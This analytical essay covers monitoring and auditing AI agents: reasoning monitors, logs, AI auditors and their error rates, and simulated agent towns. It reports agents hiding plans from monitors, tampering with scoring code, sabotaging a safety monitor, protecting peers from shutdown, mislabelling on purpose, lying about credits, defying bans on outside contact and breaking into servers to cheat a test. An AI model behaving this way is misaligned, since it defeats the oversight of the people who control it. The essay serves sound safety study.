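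Suppose a developer gives the purchasing agent 10 points for finishing a night's work. Padding its budget earns it another 2 points, because the extra machines speed up the work. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and takes away 5 points if it finds a plan to pad the budget. Honest work earns 10 points, open padding earns 7, and padding without writing about it earns 12. Training favours whatever earns the most, so if the agent stumbles on silent padding, it will learn to do more of it. The developer will see the alarming thoughts disappear and may think the training worked.

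If the developer also watches actions and catches silent padding with probability *p*, the padding earns 12 − 5*p* on average, which falls below 10 once *p* exceeds 40%. But a developer who can catch padding that reliably from actions has less need to punish the thoughts.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. They add that training answers to look good can indirectly have the same effect, because the parts of a model that write its answers often overlap with those that write its reasoning. They also warn that if developers use a monitor that reads the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training environments, the models that remain after many rounds may be those in whose reasoning the monitor finds the least.

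A removal vote could have a similar effect. If agents vote out colleagues for suspicious thoughts, and the company replaces them with models whose logs look clean, the company is selecting for clean logs. It would be safer to investigate an agent when its reasoning looks suspicious, but remove it only for what it did. The company would then sometimes have to wait for an agent to act before removing it, though it could suspend the agent or limit its permissions in the meantime.

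Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training on reasoning. They think it could sometimes make models safer, and that an unconditional promise to protect present-day reasoning might block such work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that avoids training against a monitor. It rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject a rental, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

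The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. This is promising because it suggests developers can repair some of the damage. But reasoning can predict an action without revealing the motive. A purchasing agent that wrote "I will open a second account" and then did so would score well, even if it never wrote why.

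### What logging costs

Text logs take little space. If an agent reads and writes 10 million tokens a day, at about four bytes each, its log grows by 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. Raw activations take far more. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, produces two megabytes of activations per token, or 20 terabytes a day for the same agent. A company would probably have to store only the probes' results and discard the activations, so it couldn't run a better probe on them later.

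Reading the logs costs more than keeping them. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's work with tools for customers has a "significant compute cost". Longer reasoning also adds to the cost. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing, so a company that wants lower bills may choose the larger one and end up with less informative logs.

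Privacy conflicts with a log that nobody can change. The delivery company's log will contain customers' names and addresses, which a customer may ask the company to delete. The company can store these details separately and put in the chain only a fingerprint computed from the details and a random number. The random number prevents anyone from finding an address by testing guesses against the fingerprint. The company can then delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain. Deleting them also destroys evidence, so the company should wait until any open dispute is over.

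Trade secrets limit who may read the logs. Rivals could use a model's reasoning to train their own models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer might therefore give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit an important sentence. An outside examiner could read the original on the developer's premises and use the fingerprints to confirm that it was unaltered. Publishing everything could also backfire. Korbak and colleagues point out that if users can see a model's reasoning, its developer comes under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

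A detailed log of a power grab can also show another AI system how to attempt one. If the purchasing agent hid its rentals for three months, its log would show which checks it passed and how it was eventually caught. Auditors need those details, but other agents that rent machines and models in training don't. The company could give other agents a short account of the offence and the penalty, keep the full log with the auditors, and exclude it from training data used by the company or its suppliers.

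## Can AI systems audit one another?

A busy agent might read and write 10 million tokens in a day, which would take a person about 500 hours to read at normal speed. If the logs of hundreds of agents are to be checked, other AI systems will have to do most of the checking. They certainly read fast enough, but it is less clear how much they notice, how often they accuse innocent agents, and whether they report what they find.

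### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the delivery company has an auditing agent that examines some of its other agents every week. The company should choose some of those agents at random. If the auditor examined only agents that seemed suspicious, it would miss any that were good at looking ordinary, and if it could choose freely, it could skip an agent it favored. If one agent in ten is drawn at random each week, an agent still has a 28% chance of going twelve weeks without an audit. So the company should also select any agent whose permissions have grown unusually fast, which would have led to an audit of the purchasing agent well before the fourth month.

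The auditor gathers its records before the agent knows about the audit. It needs only read access to the agent's log, the company's list of grants, and the payment records. The auditor then compares the payments with the grants and finds the account at the second provider.

The auditor now has a suspicion and should look for evidence that would separate the innocent explanation from the guilty one. The company can run a copy of the purchasing agent in a simulated market where night prices have already risen, and see whether it keeps the account, instead of waiting for real prices to rise. However, a clever agent may realise that the market isn't real.

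The auditor then writes a report with its finding, the records that support it, any other explanation that fits those records, and a list of what it didn't examine. Someone else decides what to do, because an auditor that could both accuse agents and delete them would hold the kind of combined power that Madison warned about.

### How independent is the auditor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence on a scale that runs from an agent's own account up to records made in sealed hardware, and they have built a seven-step audit protocol around those grades. The auditor lists the agents involved and what they can access, works out who controls and pays each party, and identifies the models and tools they share. It then collects records, tests the agent's behaviour, submits everything to a human for an opinion, and publishes that opinion with the grades attached.

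Accountants usually judge an auditor's independence by personal and financial ties, and treat it as something the auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 and add a separate grade for shared technology.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent it audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting |
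| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data |

If a developer won't disclose what its model shares with the auditor's, the technology grade can't go above 1. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a cheat needs only one weak point. A regulator's auditor would get 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on what the agent reported about itself.

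The delivery company's internal audit team could use a second copy of the purchasing agent's model to check the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that this audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, even counting only faults that leave a trace in such logs. They assume that each copy misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that both copies share. The second copy would then catch only about 9.9% of the faults the first missed, and they assume that an internal team reports 60% of those.

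Hiring an outside firm that uses the same model would raise the figure to 8.9%. Keeping the internal team but giving it different models, a conventional checking program and tamper-proof records would raise it to 51.6%. On these assumptions, the company should invest in different technology before hiring an outside firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these figures from inputs they chose, rather than measuring them. Within what they consider a plausible range, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also admit that a single overall grade can mislead, so a reader needs all three grades. For example, the internal team with the better technology gets a 1 overall, and so does a regulator's auditor that relies on logs the provider could rewrite, but that auditor would never discover that someone had rewritten them.

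AI systems may collect evidence and suggest explanations under the protocol, but a named human with the authority to refuse has to sign the opinion. Signing gives that person a reason to be careful, but it won't help much if they sign without reading, like the engineer who approves nine requests in ten unread.

### How many planted faults do they find?

Researchers usually test auditors by planting a fault and checking whether they find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams of researchers who investigated it found the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's first AI investigator found it only 13% of the time, mostly because it fixed on its early guesses. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

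Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to disclose it. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many passages for the tested model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. On the models trained most thoroughly against disclosure, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

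The investigator often had good evidence but used it poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the best tool, it never used that version. When it received summaries from another automated auditor, it sent the suspect model only about a third as many questions and followed up the other auditor's theories instead of its own. One set of summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator attributed this to flattery.

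Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none. A run could also count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses.

Developers can also examine a model from the inside. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that gets a model to describe what it has learned to do. With the add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool they compared. That may not be much of an advance, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool. The add-on was more useful on two models that researchers had trained to hide their abilities, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With it, these models described such hiding in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models that weren't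 hiding their abilities also did so in 15.8% of theirs. The delivery company couldn't use this method without access to the inner workings of its agents' models, which most developers keep private.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and kept two harmless ones for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made it report nothing. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to decide. He identified all five models correctly.

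The auditing agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recognised sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but its summary and average scores didn't reflect this. Evidence from a few transcripts is easily lost among so many. If five of 2,100 scored 10 for bad behaviour and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.02. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, so an auditor should report the worst behaviour it finds along with any average. However, these saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and an agent attempting a power grab would presumably try to hide it.

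### How many innocent agents do they accuse?

An auditor of working agents will spend more time on logs and software changes than on interviews. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested this kind of auditing with agents that rewrite the software around their own model, including the parts that run it, score it and record the results. An agent could tamper with that software by adding two lines that always record its accuracy as 100%. The researchers planted edits like this in real code changes, along with harmless edits in the same places that appeared to serve the same purpose.

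| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

A detection rate means little by itself. The small Qwen model (last row) found most of the tampering by flagging nearly everything. Sol's result may be slightly inflated because Sol also wrote the planted edits, but it wrote the harmless ones too, so recognizing its own style wouldn't have been enough to tell them apart.

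Wang and colleagues then ran Luna on the published records of five real systems. It found apparent tampering in all of them, in 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes. In the two longest-running systems, some of it survived from early rounds to the final version. These figures are uncertain because Luna can raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits and a round contains ten of them, it has a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Ordinary edits might cause fewer false alarms than the harmless edits in the test, which the researchers designed to resemble tampering.

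*AgentTracer* (2026) checks each step in a log against what the user asked for. In 100 logs that contained no attack, it flagged 38 of 394 steps. Human reviewers judged that the agent had departed from its instructions in 25 of those steps. The other 13 were false alarms, or 3.52% of the legitimate steps. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 legitimate steps a night would set off about seven false alarms. AgentTracer reduces this problem by identifying an attack only when a chain of suspicious steps leads back to outside material.

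### Ten guilty agents in 10,000

False alarms matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agents are misbehaving, and that an auditor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only 9 of the roughly 109 agents it flags, or about 8%, are misbehaving, even though the auditor seems very accurate.

The next step depends on the stakes. Given the delivery company's costs, suspending an agent for a night made sense if the chance of guilt was above about 1%, while deleting it made sense only above 83%. The company could therefore suspend all 109 agents but shouldn't delete any yet.

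If a second auditor is just as accurate, makes independent errors and has to agree for a flag to stand, about 9 agents remain flagged, and 8 of them are guilty. A flagged agent is now 89% likely to be guilty, but the two auditors together miss roughly one more guilty agent than the first did alone.

Shared errors undo most of this gain. Suppose half of the first auditor's false alarms come from something harmless that also misleads the second, such as an unusual contract. About 50 innocent agents then stay on the list with the 8 guilty ones, so each agent on the list has only a 14% chance of being guilty. If the auditors are copies that always agree, the second audit changes nothing. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same errors, so it would be better to check the first auditor's findings against another kind of evidence, such as invoices.

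The rates that Wang and colleagues measured would produce much longer lists. At Claude Opus 5's rates, the auditor would flag nearly 950 agents to catch 8 guilty ones. At Gemini 3.7 Flash's rates, it would flag about 22 and catch two or three. The comparison is rough because the test counted edits instead of agents, but it shows that accusations from an auditor that misses three-quarters of the tampering can be more credible than those from one that catches more.

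A company can also combine auditors in the opposite way, by following up anything that any one of them reports. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had AI models look for mistakes in the tests used to evaluate agents. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.0 Flash alone found 45.8% of the known mistakes, while five models together found 83.3%. Using more auditors this way also produces more false alarms. If five independent auditors each flag 1% of innocent agents, together they flag 4.9%, or about 490 in every 10,000. So a company should open an inquiry when any one auditor is suspicious, but remove an agent only when auditors agree.

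Frequent audits also make false accusations more likely. An innocent agent that faces this 1% risk every month has an 11% chance of at least one false accusation within a year. The number of past accusations against an agent is therefore poor evidence against it, unless the record also includes their outcomes.

### Do auditors take sides?

There is some evidence that models favour their own writing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study that measured this bias in GPT-4 at 0.520, on a scale where zero means no bias. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and favouring its own writing is different from excusing its own misconduct. There is less evidence that models favour other models from the same developer. Precautions are still simple to take. *TensorBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 examine 1,393 runs for cheating and applied a special rule whenever the agent ran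 on the same model as one of the judges.

An AI auditor may protect models outside its own family. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that all the models it tested acted to protect other models from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. This matters wherever an audit can lead to a model's removal. But models may differ. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports three patterns of behavior among four models, including full compliance with instructions. A company could test candidates before appointing them as auditors.

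An AI auditor may also distort its findings because it disapproves of how they will be used. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes mislabelling among four kinds of misconduct observed in leading models. Cyber Magazine (2026) describes a test in which models had to label conversations that broke the rules. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the labels would be used to train the behaviour out of another model. Mislabelling was less common when the labels had no such effect, and it was most noticeable in cases about mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems. The models could apparently recognise a violation and sometimes chose not to report it.

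The company could keep its auditors from knowing what will happen to an accused agent, though in a system where agents vote on removals, the auditors could probably guess. Narrow questions may work better. "Does this rental have a matching grant?" leaves less room for sympathy than "Should this agent keep its job?", and an employee can check the answer. The judges in TensorBench, for example, looked for four specific tricks, such as weakening a test so that bad code would pass, and didn't have to decide whether the work was good.

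Bias is also fairly easy to measure. The company could show an auditor the same 200 logs twice, attributing them first to a related model and then to a rival. If the auditor flags 30 under one name and 50 under the other, the names account for the difference. An auditor may still recognise a related model by its style, so having another model paraphrase the logs first would make the test fairer. The same test would reveal an auditor that is too hard on its rivals, a likely fault if it is rewarded for reporting them.

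### Who audits the auditors?

Whoever checks an auditor could also do the job badly or dishonestly. A second layer of AI auditors would therefore need its own auditors, and so would a third. A company has to stop adding layers at some point, but it has a few ways to make the last one harder to fool.

Rotating auditors makes private deals between an auditor and an agent less useful. If one of four auditors is secretly helping the purchasing agent, a permanent random assignment gives the agent a 25% chance of getting that auditor. If the company draws again each month, the chance of getting that auditor four months in a row is 0.4%. The four should not be copies of one model. Rotation can also hide a gradual increase in authority. The purchasing agent's authority grew over four months, and four auditors serving one month each would each have seen only one harmless-looking step. Each auditor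 should therefore pass on the running totals but not its opinions, so that the next one has the full history and forms its own judgment.

To test an auditor, a company might insert 20 fake violations into copies of logs, along with some clean logs to count false alarms. If the auditor finds 18, its measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The company can also plant only the tricks it has thought of. An auditor that recognises the tests can do well on them and still miss real violations, which is why one of Anthropic's projects in 2026 measured how easily an observer can tell its audit scenarios from real use. Before planting the fakes, the company should file a digital fingerprint of the list with an outside firm. Otherwise an agent or person caught in a real violation could claim that the violation was one of the tests.

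Rewarding an auditor for confirmed reports gives it a reason to look hard, but also influences where it looks. If every confirmed report earns one point, an auditor does better by finding 20 padded invoices in a month than by spending that month uncovering one hidden account. Training on such rewards may also produce auditors that find only problems the people confirming the reports can understand. Larger rewards for serious findings would give the auditor more reason to pursue the hidden account, and points for correctly clearing innocent agents would discourage it from flagging everyone.

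Human spot checks are the usual last resort, and they're better at catching frequent falsification than rare falsification. Suppose auditors produce 10,000 reports a month and people recheck 100 of them at random. If an auditor falsifies 300 reports, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it falsifies only the five that protect a power grab, the chance is about 5%. People should therefore spend part of their time on the reports that matter most, such as those on which two auditors disagreed or those about agents that can create logins. Treutlein's team succeeded with a similar approach, reading the worst transcripts instead of a random selection.

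People also miss problems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI systems fail, with and without help from an AI assistant. The assistant raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, but 35 of them never succeeded either way. A person who needs an AI assistant to check an AI auditor also has to trust the assistant.

Some checks avoid this by using no AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for technology to checks that a conventional program can carry out and anyone can repeat, if the program gets its data by a separate route. Nobody can flatter or bribe such a program, and people only have to review its code again when it changes. But it can't detect problems that its programmers didn't think of. At the delivery company, a program that compared payments with grants would have flagged the second provider's first invoice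 but not the permanent login, because an engineer had approved it.

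## What did AI agents do when researchers let them govern themselves by vote?

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten AI agents could vote to change the laws, punish a resident or delete one. The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days each, keeping the rules and jobs the same and changing only the models behind the agents. The researchers all work for the startup that built the town, and they chose the labels, such as "stability" and "collapse", that summarize how each version turned out.

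### Ten residents and a town hall

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed the four models. Every town had the same cast, so each had an agent called Mira with the same job, but not always the same model.

Each agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and it died if the level reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more from grants, which the residents awarded by vote. It could also steal credits, punch other agents or set fire to buildings. All three were illegal, but the software allowed them because the researchers wanted to see which agents would break the law and how the others would respond.

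Any agent at the town hall could propose a law, which needed 70% support to pass. An AI administrator outside the town then carried it out, for example by amending the constitution or deleting an agent. Akkil and colleagues describe the 70% as a share of the agents present, but the town's constitution required 70% of all agents. The Claude town seems to have followed the stricter rule, since proposals there passed with six votes plus the proposer's own.

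The town tested only part of the LessWrong scheme, because no human had a vote or a veto and every agent got a vote automatically. The experiment is better evidence about how agents treat one another once they have power than about how people should entrust power to them.

The instructions also encouraged conflict. One agent's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's included destabilising rivals. Agents had to maintain an influence score, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, although the same passage said that violence was criminal. No sensible company would give its agents such instructions, so the crime totals are poor evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary work. The differences between the towns are more informative, because all five had the same instructions.

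### 332 votes, about seven against

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals, votes mostly in favour | 4 |
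| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's shorter account of the study. Akkil and colleagues' agent-by-agent breakdown of the mixed town adds up to only 237 crimes, and neither account explains the difference. All the figures describe one representative run of each town. The researchers ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, though the numbers varied. They chose small, cheap models because the runs were long, so the developers' best models might have behaved differently.

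The Claude agents approved almost everything. On the first day they proposed and passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over 15 days they cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution. Yet every agent had been instructed not to vote for everything, and one agent's job was to challenge the others when they agreed too easily. Emergence AI says the pattern suggests the agents were rubber-stamping proposals.

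A more charitable explanation is that the agents settled some objections before voting, since they could comment on a proposal and its author could revise it. Some dissent may also go uncounted. If a proposal passes as soon as six agents have joined the proposer, an agent that meant to vote against it may never get the chance. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which is about what one would expect if voting stopped at six. A fairer test would keep every vote open until all the agents had voted.

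If the agents did approve proposals without scrutiny, it would matter a great deal, because the same procedure applied to taxes and to motions to delete an agent. But the Claude town had no crimes to punish, so its results don't show whether the agents would have been more careful about deleting an agent.

In the GPT-5-mini town, agents made proposals but nobody voted on them. The agents also failed to take the actions they needed to survive. A town where nobody votes avoids purges, but it also can't remove a dangerous member.

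Agents in the mixed town voted more than those in any other town and agreed less. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate below 55% as a sign of gridlock and place this town near that threshold. Emergence AI regards the town's votes as the strongest evidence of real debate. Both readings are possible, because an approval rate doesn't show whether agents considered a proposal or simply opposed its author.

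The Grok town had little time to govern itself. Two agents punched each other in the same minute, and the first theft came 73 minutes later. By the end of the first day, five of the ten agents had broken the law. Removing any of them would have taken seven votes, so at least two lawbreakers would have had to vote for it. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, the agents became so absorbed in hurting one another that they stopped earning energy. A rule that let two agents suspend a third for a few hours might have worked better than a vote, though the lawbreakers would probably have used it too.

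### The removal of Mira

The best-known removal took place in the mixed town. Mira and Flora, both running on Gemini, had labelled each other romantic partners. SAN reports that the label linked their long-term memories, and that they reinforced each other's negative reactions as the town's society broke down. They set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower, according to Infobae's *En un experimento fallido, dos agentes de IA se ‘enamoraron’, ‘desilusionaron’* (2026). In response, other agents drafted and passed a law allowing a 70% majority to delete an agent permanently.

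Mira then voted for its own deletion. Emergence AI reports that this vote was decisive and that Mira described it in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Infobae refers to remorse and suicide. The diary entry is weak evidence for either, because the agent was playing a character with a personality, a partner and a journal, and a model trained on human stories could reproduce an ending common in them.

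Mira and Flora had committed 216 of the 237 crimes (91%) in Akkil and colleagues' breakdown, and public records showed what they had done. Yet if Mira's vote was decisive, the motion did not have 70% without it, so the town could delete one of them only with that agent's consent. Evidence is unlikely to be much clearer than this, so the failure was in the town's response.

Voting was also slow. Flora burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12, so eight days of meetings and votes had not stopped the fires. The design of the town may have helped the arsonists. Agents could vote only at the town hall, and a fire closed a building for four hours, so burning the town hall also suspended voting, which was the only way to remove whoever had burned it. Nothing suggests that Mira and Flora planned this. The delivery company would make the equivalent mistake if it counted votes on machines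 that the purchasing agent can switch off.

Kade, an agent running on Claude, had twice lost its home to fires set by Flora. On day 10 it threatened Flora, then stole from Flora twice. The Kade in the all-Claude town committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to "normative drift", in which agents adopt the norms of those around them. But Kade committed only these three crimes in 4,122 actions, all against the agent that had burned its home. Its crimes look at least as much like retaliation by a resident whom the law had failed to protect.

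Other agents behaved better in the mixed town. Crimes made up 4.6% of the actions of agents running on Grok in their own town, but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The comparison rests on three agents in a single run, but it is a reason to audit agents in the group they will work with. Testing an agent among copies of itself could make it look safer or more dangerous than it would be in that group.

Akkil and colleagues don't count removal votes separately or mention Mira's. Their study therefore doesn't show how often agents tried to remove one another or how many of those charges were justified. The company has released its records of the votes, so other researchers could investigate.

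### What the logs showed

The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception. Typically, an agent told one resident after another that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the payment ledger showed that it still had credits. A count of punches, thefts and fires missed these lies because the agents told them in ordinary messages.

The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then compared each flag with the ledger, the votes and other records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 of the 29 flags as false claims of poverty.

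That total makes the Claude agents look worse than they were. The 29 flags came from about six episodes, because a lie told to five residents counted five times. The Grok town had four confirmed deceptions in about four days, or roughly one a day, compared with 1.2 a day in the Claude town. The Gemini town lasted as long as the Claude town and had only five confirmed deceptions, but the researchers could not check another eight flags there. The model that flagged deceptions also came from the same family as the Gemini town's agents, and may have missed some of their deceptions as a result.

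The other 11 flags in the Claude town came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would respond. The town's rules about testable research rewarded this, even though voters had expected the rules to make research more honest. Akkil and colleagues left these cases out of the total because the agents had declared the experiments.

In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 of 28 flags, found seven false and could not check the other nine. Some false flags were against agents that had told the truth about someone else's crimes, so if flags had led directly to punishment, some witnesses would have been punished. In the Gemini town, for example, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The model flagged the complaint as a fabrication, though the records supported both charges.

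One of the claims that nobody could check was an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. The boast was presumably false, since no tool in the town could do that, but there was no record to compare it with. A company could reduce this problem by requiring agents to cite a log entry whenever they accuse someone or ask for money.

Checking the records was a much better way to settle disputes. In the Gemini town, one complaint contained the claim that Spark had never stolen anything, but the log showed that it had. In the mixed town, Flora announced that a new article of the constitution was in force after it had been voted down. Thirty-seven hours after a proposal failed, another agent that had voted on it announced that it had passed. Agents can lie about results without altering any ballots, which is a good reason to publish every tally where all the voters can see it.

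Even an official record can be wrong. The mixed town approved a proposal to create a new agent named Lux, and the town hall's record listed the decision as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. Akkil and colleagues count a statement about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed, but an agent that trusted the town hall's record might have said the same thing in good faith. A log should therefore contain evidence that a decision took effect. For example, a record that someone tried a cancelled login and failed is more useful than an entry that says "Login cancelled".

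The monitoring software sent actions to the model in batches of 50, and if a batch failed, it recorded all 50 as innocent. This happened four times each in the Claude and Grok towns. It probably changed little, since it affected at most 200 actions in each town. In a working audit, though, an agent that could crash the monitor could get its own actions recorded as innocent, so the software should mark actions in failed batches as unchecked.

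### Votes for sale

Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could verify only two trades. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome each cast the vote they had promised the other. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote but soon returned them and declared in public that it was not for sale. The researchers also looked for bribes to harm a third agent and found five offers in the Grok town, but no completed deal in any town.

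This is mildly reassuring about open corruption, at least among these models. But the Grok agents died within days and may not have had time to keep their promises. The researchers also counted a trade only if they found an explicit offer and a matching vote, so they would have missed two agents that always supported each other's proposals without discussing it. Agents had a motive to do this, because an accepted proposal raised its author's influence score. In the Claude town, where almost everyone voted for almost everything, such an arrangement would have looked the same as ordinary agreement.

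### Newer models and a forged memo

Emergence AI published a second experiment in September 2026, with larger and more recent models. According to Inc. Russia, it had eight towns of ten agents, seven that each ran on a single model (including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro) and one that used a mix. Changing the constitution required votes from 70% of the living agents. The researchers ran each town only once and staged several attacks, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

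On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. In every town, the agents began to act on the claim without first checking it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini agents passed a law to preserve their legacy. Over the next five days they passed several more amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. Some of the DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to refute it publicly.

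Approving laws without scrutiny is more serious here than in the first experiment, because the laws responded to an emergency that did not exist. Waiting a day after a vote before putting a law into effect would have left time for a correction like the DeepSeek agents', but not for one as slow as the Claude agents'. A longer delay would help only if somebody used the time to check. The company could assign one agent to verify the factual claims behind every proposal and delay the vote until that agent had reported.

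*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes another scenario, in which agents believed false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. This is close to a removal based on a false charge, which is what a system for removing agents most needs to prevent. It is unclear what the victim was accused of, or whether any true evidence also supported the charge. Even if the target was guilty, a group that doesn't check accusations will eventually remove an innocent agent.

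Warnings did not always change behaviour either. In an earlier attack, the researchers sent the agents links to a harmful page. Agents in all seven towns still running recognised the danger and alerted the others, but some agents kept interacting with the material, and a few saved it to memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

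The newer agents' messages were also harder to read. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reports that the GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their words, while Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon around other agents. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, saw clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. Shorthand alone is weak evidence of that, since people who work together also develop it. Whatever the cause, a human hearing an appeal against an agent's removal would need the messages translated, and might have to rely on another AI system to do it.

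The agents in the Claude town made the most ambitious collective decision: while studying their economy, they concluded that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels and received replies from four real people. The researchers imposed restrictions four times, including a direct ban in the agents' instructions, but the agents kept pursuing the goal. Once the researchers closed off the means of contact, the agents decided that further attempts were pointless and took a collective "vow of silence", despite instructions to carry on working. Messages between them fell by about 81%, so the researchers had far less to read just when the agents had begun to disobey together.

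## What did the records show when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power, but they took control of servers that nobody had entrusted to them. The incident gives more direct evidence than any simulated town on whether agents object when others misbehave, and whether logs reveal the misbehaviour in time.

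The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

### A test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of text that proves it got in. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, supposedly isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

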